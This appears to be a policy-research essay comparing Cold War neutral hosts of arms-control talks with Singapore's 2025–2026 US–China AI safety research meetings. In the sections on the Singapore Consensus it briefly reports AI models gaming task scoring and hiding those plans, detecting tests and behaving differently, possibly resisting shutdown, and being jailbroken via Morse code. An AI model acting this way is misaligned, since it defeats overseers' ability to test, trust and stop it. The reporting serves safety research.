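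Others doubt that bias helps. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, and that third parties likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to become its mediators. If so, the datasets contain too few effective mediators. Lee (2013), in *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest*, found that neither impartiality nor interest in the outcome affected success on its own, but their sum did. An impartial mediator with little at stake might then do no better than a partisan one with much at stake, which could explain why studies of bias alone disagree.

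Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, studies teams of mediators rather than single mediators. She finds that teams with ties to both sides have an advantage, because each party then has someone it trusts to watch over its interests. This is hard to reconcile with Beardsley's poor results for multiple mediators, unless a team's balance matters and its size does not. The equivalent in AI would be a summit hosted jointly by an American ally and a close partner of China.

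### What carries over to AI meetings

Nearly all of this research is about ending wars. *Blueprints and Blind Spots* (2026), a review in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, covers 395 articles published between 1966 and 2025 and organises them around the design of peace processes. The older data may be going out of date even for wars. *Disaggregated mediation* (2025) describes a decline in comprehensive peace agreements and a shift towards local talks on single issues.

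An AI safety meeting differs more than any of these. It has no ceasefire or treaty to count, and the participants expect to meet again. The settlement rates therefore have no counterpart in AI. Neither do the estimates for manipulation, because none of the four hosts can play that role. Svensson's findings on bias are also a poor guide because they depend on an unequal contest between a recognised government and a rebel group, whereas Washington and Beijing are both powerful, recognised governments.

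The value of information plausibly carries over from wars to rivalry between AI blocs. The mechanism should be the same, although the facts are different, and it favours hosts with their own test results.

The findings on durability partly apply to AI talks. Governments that agree to something because a host has made refusal embarrassing can drop it once the summit ends and the press leaves. A host without leverage is less likely to produce such an agreement, so the advantage of facilitation is suggestive here, but such a host depends more on the rivals already wanting an agreement. Durability would also need a new measure, because "no new crisis within five years" means little for two countries that were not in a military crisis over AI to begin with. Possible measures include whether the same institutions keep sending people of the same rank, or whether laboratories still use a shared test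 two years later.

Researchers also can't correct for selection in the usual way, because there are only four main hosts and one pair of rivals. They can instead try to find out what each government was already prepared to do before it was invited. Most of that evidence is still confidential for recent AI meetings, but much of it is in the archives for the Cold War.

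## The Cold War record of neutral and non-aligned hosts

Neutral states hosted many of the talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear weapons, and non-aligned states took part in some of them. In the five cases below, neutrality clearly helped once, at the European security conference that ended in Helsinki in 1975. Neutrality may also partly explain the success of a long-running, Swedish-led group of seismologists. In the other cases, neutral states mostly provided a place to meet.

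### Geneva, 1958: an agreement based on one explosion

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the West did the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. President Dwight Eisenhower replied by proposing that technical experts study how to detect violations of a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed, which surprised Washington. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein 1966), which draws on the negotiating records and interviews with participants, reports that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had thought Soviet acceptance extremely unlikely, and that the State Department had sent the second of two letters making the proposal without consulting the Defense Department.

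Khrushchev offered to hold the talks in Moscow. Eisenhower (1958) answered that Geneva "would be preferable from our standpoint", and the Swiss government consented. The United Nations provided rooms and staff. A representative of its Secretary-General sometimes acted as a go-between, but Jacobson and Stein found no evidence that he influenced the basic course of the talks. No experts from neutral states took part. Experts from the United States, Britain, France and Canada sat on one side, and those from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania on the other.

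The Conference of Experts lasted from 1 July to 21 August. Underground explosions were the hardest problem, because earthquakes send out similar waves. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so every station should record a push first, whereas an earthquake usually pushes in some directions and pulls in others. To tell the two apart, the experts wanted clear records of the first movement from at least five stations. Smaller explosions send out weaker waves, so the stations must be closer together to detect them.

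The size of the network therefore depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. Scoville, who advised the US delegation, describes the bargaining in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. For explosions of one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT), the first Western design needed about 650 stations, while the Soviets proposed 100. When the West suggested five kilotons instead, it proposed 160–170 stations and the Soviets proposed 130. The Soviets accepted the Western number just before the conference ended. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, credit the compromise design to Sir William Penney, the head of the British delegation, which means that an American ally acted as the formulator.

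The agreed control system had these main features:

- 160 to 170 posts on land, about 60 of them on islands, and about 10 ships.
- About 30 specialists at each post, with 15 to 20 posts on Soviet territory.
- Identification of at least 90% of earthquakes as large as a five-kiloton explosion. That would leave 20 to 100 unexplained events a year, which inspectors would have to visit.
- Air sampling for radioactive debris. Over a country's own territory, that country's aircraft would do the sampling with foreign observers on board.

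Scoville counted the sampling flights, the posts on Soviet soil and the principle of inspection as major Soviet concessions. Many American delegates arrived suspecting that the Soviets wanted a system they could evade, but changed their minds, partly because the Soviets pressed for a more sensitive network than the West did. If Scoville was right, the Soviet delegation came to Geneva wanting an agreement, and the choice of city had little to do with the result.

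Eisenhower then offered to negotiate a treaty "on the basis of the experts' report", and the three nuclear powers began talks in Geneva on 31 October. But the experts had based their seismic estimates on a single underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

That October, the United States set off seven more underground explosions in the Hardtack II series, and five produced useful seismic records. In January 1959, the American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that small tests would be harder to detect than the experts had thought. An explosion of a given size now seemed to match a weaker earthquake, and weak earthquakes are far more common. The same week, a panel of American specialists looked for ways to improve the network without adding manned posts, according to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*.

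Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. When the scientists met again in November 1959, they disagreed about how to turn an explosion's yield, Y, in kilotons into a seismic magnitude, M. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, gives the two formulas:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas give almost the same magnitude for a 20-kiloton explosion, 4.95 and 5.07, but for one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude, so a gap of 0.55 means about 3.5 times as many earthquakes that could be mistaken for a test. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000 earthquakes a year stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now said 25,000, while the Soviets said 7,400 and later 3,000.

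The Soviets obtained their formula by leaving out the smaller explosions and recalculating some magnitudes, and they objected to the American seismographs. The Americans introduced a new theory that exploding a device in a large cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. Barth found that every scientist sided with his own country, even though the American team included both a prominent supporter and a declared opponent of a test ban. He found no sign that the Americans had instructions to stress disagreement, or that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. The data were uncertain enough for each side to sincerely interpret them in its own way. The theory of epistemic communities relies on experts' shared beliefs, which in this case had rested on very little evidence.

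Britain proposed that people from neutral countries fill a considerable share of the jobs at the control system's posts, but a minister told Parliament in 1959 that Soviet proposals would exclude them (Hansard, 1959). According to *Deadlock at Geneva* (Papers Past), the Soviet delegate objected to international staffing even at posts in India, Sweden and Mexico. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, and the three-power conference ended the following January.

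Tests of dangerous AI abilities could fail in a similar way. Methods that scientists agree on after studying a few models may not suit the next generation, and one side may have the new results first. A host could reduce this risk by getting both sides to agree in advance on how to share new data and when to revise the methods.

### The eight non-aligned members, 1962

Test-ban talks resumed in Geneva in March 1962 within a larger body, the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated its membership, keeping five states from each alliance and adding eight that belonged to neither: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt). Khrushchev had earlier suggested Ghana and Indonesia, but the two powers replaced them with states less hostile to the West. The United States suggested Sweden. France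 boycotted the committee, so only 17 states took part.

The three nuclear powers still negotiated among themselves, in a subcommittee. The eight read its records, asked questions in the full committee and made suggestions. Of the eight, only Sweden always had technical advisers on its delegation, and it could also consult a seismological station at Uppsala University. Its independent expertise was limited, however. The chief American delegate pointed out that Swedish stations had detected only one of the recent American underground tests. American scientists came to Geneva to brief the eight, and by early April the Swedish delegate said he knew of no marked difference between the scientists' view of detection and Sweden's.

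On 16 April, the eight presented a joint memorandum drafted by Ethiopia, India and Sweden. They proposed a monitoring system based on existing national observation posts, with new posts where the parties agreed on them. An international commission of scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, would process the data and report on suspicious events. A country where such an event took place would have to supply the facts and "could invite" the commission to visit.

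The eight did not say whether a country could refuse a visit, which was the main point in dispute between East and West. An earlier draft had come closer to requiring inspections, but India's delegate, Arthur Lall, insisted on vaguer wording, which he believed put the text midway between the two sides. When the Americans and British asked what it meant, the eight declined to explain. Jacobson and Stein write that they declined because an explanation could have destroyed the compromise among the eight and made them appear to take sides, and because some delegates feared going beyond their technical knowledge.

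The Soviet Union accepted the memorandum as a basis for talks, and the United States promised to consider it seriously. Each then interpreted it to fit its earlier position. In the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's three-power subcommittee, the Soviet delegate argued that the eight wanted national posts instead of an international network. The Western delegates argued that the text made inspections obligatory. The American delegation reported in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee* that it had "carefully hedged all discussions of memo" to protect the US position. Washington suggested bringing one or more of the eight into the subcommittee, but Moscow refused.

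The memorandum gave the two sides a common text to discuss but did not bring them closer on inspections. The United States resumed atmospheric testing ten days after the eight presented the memorandum. Jacobson and Stein conclude that by June the new forum appeared to have done nothing to advance an agreement. A delegate at the United Nations was more positive, saying the memorandum had "certainly unfrozen the situation".

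The treaty that followed resembles what some non-aligned states had asked for. In the committee's first sessions, Brazil had proposed an immediate end to tests in the atmosphere and under water, which other countries could detect without inspections, and India had made a similar case. The treaty signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. But President John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already offered in September 1961 to give up atmospheric tests, before the eight joined the talks.

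The eight may have had more influence through public pressure. American officials began to revise their position in late April 1962. Jacobson and Stein think the main cause was the reaction to the new American tests, including in the committee, but they also cite better detection research and the military's declining interest in further tests. Barth gives more weight to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which fits Zartman's idea that rivals settle when a conflict becomes too painful. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded the treaty in Moscow with none of the eight present.

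The treaty avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of them, or about one a week, according to Richards and Zavales.

### The seismologists who kept meeting

Sweden returned to the problem of underground tests in 1976. At the disarmament conference in Geneva, the successor to the Eighteen Nation Committee, its delegate proposed a group of experts to consider how countries could monitor a complete ban together (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, 1976). The conference approved the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July. Console, in *The GSE Story*, describes earlier work on the idea, with a 1969 study that envisaged 50 to 100 high-quality seismic stations and a 1973 meeting of experts in Geneva that included two of the Swedish seismologists.

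The group's task was to design a monitoring system, not to negotiate a ban. It had met four times by August 1977, when it agreed on first drafts of the remaining chapters of its final report, according to a confidential account by the Canadian government seismologist Basham (1977). Its members kept working after three-power negotiations on a complete ban lapsed in 1980. In 1984, a few months after Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe, the group unanimously adopted its third report, as its chairman told the Conference on Disarmament (1984). It held its 32nd session in the summer of 1991, having met about twice a year.

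Formal negotiations on a complete test ban began only in 1994. Their mandate, published by the Acronym Institute, required negotiators to take the group's work into account. The United Nations adopted the treaty in 1996. It has not entered into force, but a preparatory organisation runs its international monitoring system. Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, wrote that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four planned technologies, largely because of the group. His position gave him an interest in crediting the group, but the mandate supports his claim that the negotiators used its work.

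Ola Dahlman, a Swede, was chairman from 1983 to 1996. He later led the working group on verification and advised Sweden's foreign ministry, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Ola Dahlman*. In *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013), he stresses that the scientific work began long before the treaty negotiations. Sweden had campaigned for a ban since the 1960s, but it belonged to neither alliance, which probably made a Swedish chairman easier for both sides to accept.

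Neutrality is only one possible explanation. Ringdal came from Norway, a NATO member, and held his post for as long as the group existed, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute he directed. Sweden had good seismologists, who would have been useful whatever its foreign policy. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little by taking part, because designing a network did not commit them to a test ban. Both had invested in seismology since about 1960 to monitor each other's tests.

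The group did not end the political deadlock either. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could already monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, so the main obstacle by then was political. The group gave governments a design they could use when they changed their minds, which took them 18 years. A continuing series of AI safety meetings could have similar value if it produced tests that both governments might later adopt. But a test for today's AI models would probably be out of date long before 18 years.

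### Helsinki and Vienna

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), neutral states offered little beyond good offices. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the preparations in 1969 shows that US officials thought Geneva less suitable because of other activities there. They considered Vienna and Helsinki, but also sending delegations to Moscow or Washington, so a neutral venue was convenient but not essential. That September, Finland's foreign minister said his country would be pleased to host if both powers wanted it, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Finland* (1969).

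The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Bilateral Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT)* (1975) records that preliminary talks took place in Helsinki from 17 November to 22 December 1969 and that the main talks opened in Vienna the following April. The host states had no part in the negotiations. Henry Kissinger, the US national security adviser, and the Soviet ambassador dealt with some of the hardest questions through a private channel in Washington. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the first agreements in Moscow in 1972. Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed a second treaty in Vienna in 1979, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December ended its chances of approval by the US Senate, and Austria could do nothing to save it.

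The neutral states did much more at the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, where they were full participants. They were among the 35 states that signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975. The OSCE's *Crafting European security* describes 22 months of diplomacy before the signing. The Soviet Union wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders, while Western governments wanted commitments on human rights and freer movement of people and information. The conference decided by consensus, so each side needed wording the other would accept. Switzerland, Austria, Sweden and Finland could propose such wording without either alliance treating it as the other's draft.

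The historian Nuenlist writes that it is "commonly accepted" that these four states played a crucial role in working out compromises. He quotes a Swiss delegate who said his country had gone from outsider to "central actor" in less than three years. Historians broadly agree with the delegates on this, though delegates have an incentive to rate their own work highly.

Yugoslavia, a founder of the Non-Aligned Movement, took part as well. Dragišić's *Yugoslavia and the Helsinki Summit in 1975* uses presidential archives to show that the country strongly supported overcoming Europe's division into blocs. But Yugoslavia also had its own interests, and Zivotic (2025) describes its efforts to preserve the principle that existing borders were inviolable. This fits Zartman and Touval's view that third parties usually have a stake in the outcome.

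Neutral drafting would have achieved little if the blocs had not wanted a conference, and states on both sides of Europe had proposed one. The Final Act was not legally binding, and the participants soon quarrelled over human rights. Still, they kept meeting, and the conference became a permanent organisation, the OSCE, in 1995.

### An East–West institute in Austria

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) began as an initiative of President Lyndon Johnson's administration, which wanted to build bridges to the Eastern bloc through scientific cooperation. The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, supported the idea. Scientific organisations from 12 countries signed the charter in London in 1972, according to IIASA's *Science Diplomacy*. They came from both alliances and from Japan. Austria was not represented among the signatories, but it provided the site, a former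 imperial palace at Laxenburg, near Vienna. Researchers from East and West worked there on energy, the environment and health, and avoided military subjects.

Early in Ronald Reagan's presidency, the institute lost one of its two largest backers when the US government cancelled its yearly contribution of $2.3 million, which was as much as the Soviet Union paid. Reagan also persuaded the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, to end Britain's participation, according to Meadows, an American environmental scientist. Austria's chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, raised the matter with Reagan, but being the neutral host did not give Austria enough influence to change his mind. In March 1982, Reagan signed a reply confirming that American support would end, as a National Security Council (1982) memorandum shows.

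The institute survived because the American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over as the US member and raised private money for about a decade, according to the Academy's *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*. In December 1989, President George H. W. Bush determined that IIASA did useful work and merited US support, according to a grant record on Grantome. The US government resumed full funding in 1992.

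IIASA's structure probably protected it more than Austria's neutrality did. Its members were scientific organisations rather than governments, so a private academy could take the US seat without the administration rejoining. Other members also kept paying. The host of an AI institute could protect it the same way, by admitting scientific bodies as members and not relying on any one government's money. This would be harder if the institute needed access to advanced models or chips, because a government could restrict those even when private donors were willing to pay.

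### How much did neutrality contribute?

The table separates SALT from the European security conference because neutral states did very different things in them.

| Case | What neutral or non-aligned states supplied | Other explanations for the result | Role of neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts | A venue | Soviet interest in an agreement, a British compromise | Small |
| Eighteen Nation Committee | A joint memorandum, public pressure | The Cuban crisis, less military need for tests | Small |
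| Group of Scientific Experts | The proposal, the chairman, expertise | Technical skill, low political cost | Partial |
| SALT | Venues | Both powers wanted limits and had other channels | Small |
| European security conference | Compromise texts | Both blocs wanted a conference | Large |
| IIASA | A site | American initiative, private money | Small |

These ratings are judgements, and the one for the Conference of Experts could be higher. Eisenhower preferred not to send his scientists to Moscow, and Khrushchev might have refused Washington. Even so, the two sides needed only a place outside both capitals, not necessarily in a neutral country.

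Pugwash, the best-known channel between Western and Soviet scientists, began in Canada, a NATO member. Twenty-two scientists met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957, with money from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist born nearby. The organisers had considered meeting in India, but the Suez crisis disrupted the plan. A private invitation and a personal connection were enough for the Soviet participants. Britain's part in the 1958 compromise also shows that an ally of one side can supply a text that both accept.

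The neutral states that achieved most had something to offer besides neutrality. Sweden had seismologists, and the neutral states at the European conference had a vote and skilled drafters. This fits the statistical finding that mediators do better when they have more information. It also suggests that at an AI meeting, Singapore's or Switzerland's technical skill may matter more than its position between the camps.

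Cold War neutrals also had a protection that AI hosts lack. The Soviet Union had made Austrian neutrality a condition for withdrawing its troops in 1955, so it had a reason to respect that neutrality. *Neutrality and Neutralism in the Global Cold War* adds that Austria and Finland could remain neutral partly because they were minor players. No similar bargain between Washington and Beijing protects Singapore's freedom to work with both, and India is too large for either power to be indifferent to its choice.

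The Moscow treaty shows that rivals can reach an agreement without a neutral host, and the 1962 memorandum shows that a proposal from non-aligned states is not enough to produce one. But the five cases cannot show how much neutrality helps on average, because nobody has a full list of neutral governments' unsuccessful invitations. The cases are also not independent, since all five involve the same two rivals and the 1976 group built on the science and diplomacy of the earlier test-ban talks.

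Chance could also explain much of the pattern. The group of experts, the European conference and IIASA all lasted for decades. If any competent host, neutral or not, had an even chance of starting something that durable, three or more successes out of five would occur half the time.

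## Singapore's scientific meetings of 2025 and 2026

Singapore has twice brought Chinese and American AI scientists together to agree on research priorities, in April 2025 and in May 2026. Each time the organisers published the resulting text with the participants' names, so outsiders can check attendance and see who returned. Chinese participation grew in 2026, when Chinese companies joined for the first time. But neither list includes anyone from a US federal agency or a Chinese ministry, and most of the visible results so far are Singapore's own.

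### One day in April 2025

The 2025 meeting was the second Singapore Conference on AI. The first, in December 2023, had produced 12 questions about the future of AI, and Teo told the guests at the second that they would now "move from questions to action". They met a week before Singapore's general election. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had drawn thousands of machine-learning researchers to the city at the same time, so many of the scientists at the meeting probably already had a reason to be there.

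The planning committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence survey that 33 governments had backed, and on research agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI safety institute and others. One agenda came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency whose staff do not appear among the participants. Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, reported that the organisers released the finished text on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting. That pace suggests the participants had little left to settle when they met.

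Most of the ideas were already in circulation, so Singapore deserves only part of the credit for them. The new element was a single version with both Chinese and Western names on it.

The text names 113 people. The conference website, SCAI (2025), lists 111 participants with their posts, and their seniority varies a good deal. OpenAI sent its head of safety systems and the Shanghai AI Laboratory sent its lead on safe AI, while one of the Tsinghua participants was an assistant researcher. Davies wrote that "leaders from 11 countries" attended, which makes the meeting sound more like a summit than it was.

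### Three research areas and a shared interest

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* groups its topics into three areas.

- Assessing risk: a model may have dangerous knowledge that ordinary tests miss. One model consistently explained how to build bombs when users asked in Morse code, and researchers found this out only after its release.
- Building safe systems: a model that learns from scores may find ways to raise its score without doing the task. One model looked for flaws in the scoring of its programming work and wrote "let's hack" as it did so. When its developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them.
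- Control after deployment: operators need a way to shut a system down. This is difficult if the system runs on many machines, or if it is driving a car and something else has to take over safely. A more capable system might also try to prevent the shutdown.

The participants argue that competitors share an interest in some of this knowledge, such as thresholds for unacceptable risk, methods for verifying developers' claims about their systems, and records of serious incidents. A country that discovers a new system could help criminals anywhere may want to warn others so that they can protect themselves too.

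They also caution that, while warning others about a dangerous system can be in everyone's interest, methods for drawing even more dangerous abilities out of a system may be too sensitive to share. In doing so, they partly concede that the aviation comparison is weak.

One proposed remedy is a "double-blind" test, in which the tester could not see the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the developer could not see exactly which tests the tester ran. Rivals could then check each other's models without handing over their own models or tests. Participants thought this was technically possible, but said that engineers still had to build it and that nobody had settled how much access each kind of test requires.

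### Three days in May 2026

At India's AI summit in February 2026, Singapore announced plans for a second meeting, according to a factsheet from its digital ministry (MDDI), *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026). IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* gives the dates as 17 to 19 May and the venue as a hotel on the resort island of Sentosa. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part. ICLR was not held in Singapore this time, so a nearby conference cannot fully explain the turnout.

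*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July, added a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that developers do not prevent. The 2025 text covered this in a short passage at the end of its section on control. The contributors made it a separate area because incidents had multiplied, especially cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent. New models had also raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Research problems in this area include how to repair such flaws before attackers exploit them and how to screen orders for synthetic DNA worldwide.

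The contributors also changed their assessment of existing tests. In 2025 they quoted a broad consensus that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. By 2026 they called behaviour that undermines control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". For example, some models can detect tests and behave differently in response. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, saw this so often in an Anthropic model that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of how well the model was aligned.

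The Geneva experts of 1958 failed in roughly this situation, when new data overturned their estimates within months. The Singapore group revised its text after a year, and its Chinese and American scientists both accepted the bad news. This was much easier for them because no treaty depended on the answer.

A companion report covers AI agents, systems that can plan and act with little human oversight. It sets out ten principles, including least privilege (an agent should have only the access its task requires), traceable identity (others should be able to tell which agent took an action) and interruptibility (operators should be able to stop the agent). For each principle, it describes guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, along with industry practice. It therefore deals with what companies should do as well as what scientists should study, although the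 main text still excludes policy research.

One research topic the contributors propose in the 2026 text is hardware that would let companies, "or even state actors", prove they are keeping their commitments without revealing secrets. Such hardware would serve a similar purpose to the Cold War's seismic stations. Washington and Beijing currently have no such commitments to verify, but the seismologists of the 1970s and 1980s also worked on verification years before governments were ready to negotiate a ban.

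### Who came, and who came back

The table classifies everyone named in each text, except five people who appear only in the 2026 secretariat, first by the location of their organisation and then by its type. Organisations that work across borders are classified by the location of their head office, but Google DeepMind counts as American because its owner is. A few cases required judgement, so differences of two or three people mean little.

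| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All people named | 113 | 115 |
| *By location* | | |
| Mainland China | 15 | 21 |
| United States | 44 | 33 |
| Singapore | 21 | 29 |
| Other countries and international bodies | 33 | 32 |
| *By type* | | |
| Universities and research institutes | 47 | 38 |
| Companies | 19 | 23 |
| Governments and intergovernmental bodies | 21 | 15 |
| Non-profit groups | 26 | 39 |

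The Chinese share of participants rose from 13% to 18%. Chinese institutions sent one participant for every three from American ones in 2025, and nearly two for every three in 2026. Their total grew by only six people, from 15 to 21, but the mix of institutions changed a good deal. In 2025, none of the 15 worked for a Chinese company. Eight worked at Tsinghua, and the rest came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

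In 2026, Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and the smaller firm RealAI each had one person on the list. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, is not on the list for either year. Neither meeting had Chinese officials. The closest were two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

By contrast, the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had fewer people on the list, with ten in 2025 and six in 2026, and none of the ten returned. RAND, Redwood Research and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were on the 2025 list but not the 2026 one. The same was true of xAI, Elon Musk's company, but its only representative, Dan Hendrycks, returned under another organisation's name. The only American government body in 2025 was a New York City office, and there was none in 2026. The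 British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office had people on both lists, and India's IT ministry joined in 2026.

Of the 113 people listed in 2025, 36 were listed again in 2026, including all eight members of the original planning committee. The rate was about the same for people from Chinese institutions, at five out of 15. But 17 of the 36 had organising or writing roles in 2026, and only 19 of that year's 94 ordinary contributors had been on the 2025 list. People who meet once for a day or two have little time to develop the shared beliefs that Haas's theory of expert communities requires.

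The clearest change from 2025 to 2026 is that people at Chinese organisations did more of the writing. None of the five writing coordinators in 2025 worked for a Chinese organisation, but two of the seven in 2026 did, and one of them, Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, was among the three lead writers. People at Chinese organisations also held two of the eight seats on the 2025 planning committee and five of the 14 on the 2026 steering committee. If rivals look for traps in each other's drafts, sharing the drafting is more useful than inviting a few more people to comment.

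Participant lists leave out the people who declined and the people Singapore never invited. The absence of US federal officials could mean that Washington declined, wasn't invited, or had nobody who could travel that week. The lists also don't show who spoke or who reported to a government afterwards. A professor who advises ministers may matter more than an official who does not, but the lists don't show that difference.

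### Why Singapore hosts

Singapore's ministers give several reasons for hosting the meetings, and the most basic is that the country is exposed to AI developed elsewhere. In 2025 Teo said that citizens would be "at the receiving end" of AI without much say over its direction. At the second meeting, Teo said that a few companies and countries hold much of the world's advanced AI capability, so other countries may come to depend on systems they can neither control nor fully inspect. A government in that position has good reason to want the developers' home countries to talk about safety, whichever is ahead.

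Singapore also has a commercial reason to host these meetings, beyond the general wish to compete on trust. Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, reports that Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, compared AI with finance in a speech at a forum on ties with China in September 2026. Tan said Singapore became a financial centre without the largest domestic market because firms from different parts of the world could operate there with confidence. An AI centre on that model would need American and Chinese firms to feel equally at ease there.

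The last reason is influence. Teo (2026) argued in May, in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office*, that small countries cannot individually shape the development of AI but can together influence norms and standards. Singapore, which has 6 million people, convenes the Forum of Small States, a United Nations group with about 108 members.

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who helped plan both meetings, gave Davies a different account. He said the Paris summit of February 2025 had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and that Singapore's government was clever to show otherwise. He said companies came because they could share their safety concerns without sharing their "secret sauce". By his account, Singapore took an opportunity that the governments in Paris had missed, by asking scientists about research instead of asking governments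 for a declaration.

Tegmark is an interested party. In 2026 he took part for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The institute had five other people on the list. Still, his account and the ministers' are compatible. Singapore wants the subject discussed, wants the business, and would be hurt if either power's systems failed badly.

### Is agreement on research topics cheap?

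A sceptic could say that the participants gave up nothing, since they spoke for themselves, promised no money, and endorsed a list long enough to include everyone's preferred topic. Bengio and colleagues admit that not all contributors agree on how to rank the topics. This is a serious limitation in a list of priorities, because it gives little help to a funder who has money for only three projects.

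Even nonbinding statements can be informative if the participants had reason to say something else, and on some topics they did. The 2025 text calls for research on tracking AI hardware, "both legal and illegal", at a time when Beijing was objecting to American limits on chip exports. It also calls for ways to prevent unwanted distillation, in which one developer trains a model to imitate another's. Research on both topics would help American companies and officials more than Chinese ones. Another topic, outside auditing, would be unwelcome to some companies in either country. People from Chinese institutions and American companies nevertheless let their names appear above the whole list.

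This is better evidence that participants tolerated the texts than that they agreed with them. A participant who disliked one paragraph out of dozens could ignore it, since nobody had to act on it. The published texts also leave out the bargaining. Bengio and colleagues mention "productive points of discussion on some points of disagreement" but do not identify them, and without the earlier drafts, outsiders cannot tell which passages were weakened or removed.

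The organisers have two replies. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by officials of the host agency, describes the Consensus as a shared roadmap, a common language and a "living document" that will change with the technology. On this view, the first list matters less than the habit of revising it together, and the 2026 edition supports that part of their reply. In the second reply, Bengio and colleagues concede that technical solutions will be "far from sufficient" without strong policies. They add that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to prevent them, but market incentives were too weak to make companies do it.

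That concession supports the sceptic's case. If the obstacle is that companies do not use existing methods, agreeing on which new methods to look for will not remove it. But the participants give up little by agreeing, which makes the meetings possible, just as it helped the Cold War seismologists to keep meeting. The value of the Singapore agreement depends on whether anyone uses it.

### What has followed

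Funding would be the most direct sign of an effect, since the stated purpose of the 2026 text is to drive investment in safety research. Teo mentioned offers of funding at the second meeting but named no funder, project or amount. Lee (2026), in *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years*, reports that S$1 billion will go to public AI research between 2025 and 2030. This money comes from the country's general research budget, and a government that wants to be an AI centre would probably have spent it anyway.

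Singapore has also carried out joint tests. Its AI safety institute worked with its South Korean counterpart to test whether AI agents leak data in 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks, according to the institute's web page *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Agents sometimes completed the task but mishandled the data. In another exercise, participants from 14 countries across Asia and the Pacific tried to make AI applications reveal private information in English and regional languages.

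These tests are hard to credit to the Consensus, because Singapore was doing this work before the Consensus existed and would probably have continued without it. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes a joint testing report with Japan that Teo announced at the Paris summit, more than two months before the first Singapore meeting. An earlier regional exercise, in 2024, included people from China. The tests may still strengthen Singapore as a host, because they give it information that does not come from its guests.

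Official references to the Consensus come mostly from Singapore. Teo cited it before other governments at the United Nations in July 2026 (*Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*). An outsider, an adviser to the International AI Safety Report, mentioned it in February while questioning Teo on a panel (Teo, 2026, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*). None of this shows that Washington or Beijing has used the text. A reference in an American testing standard or a Chinese regulation would be much better evidence.

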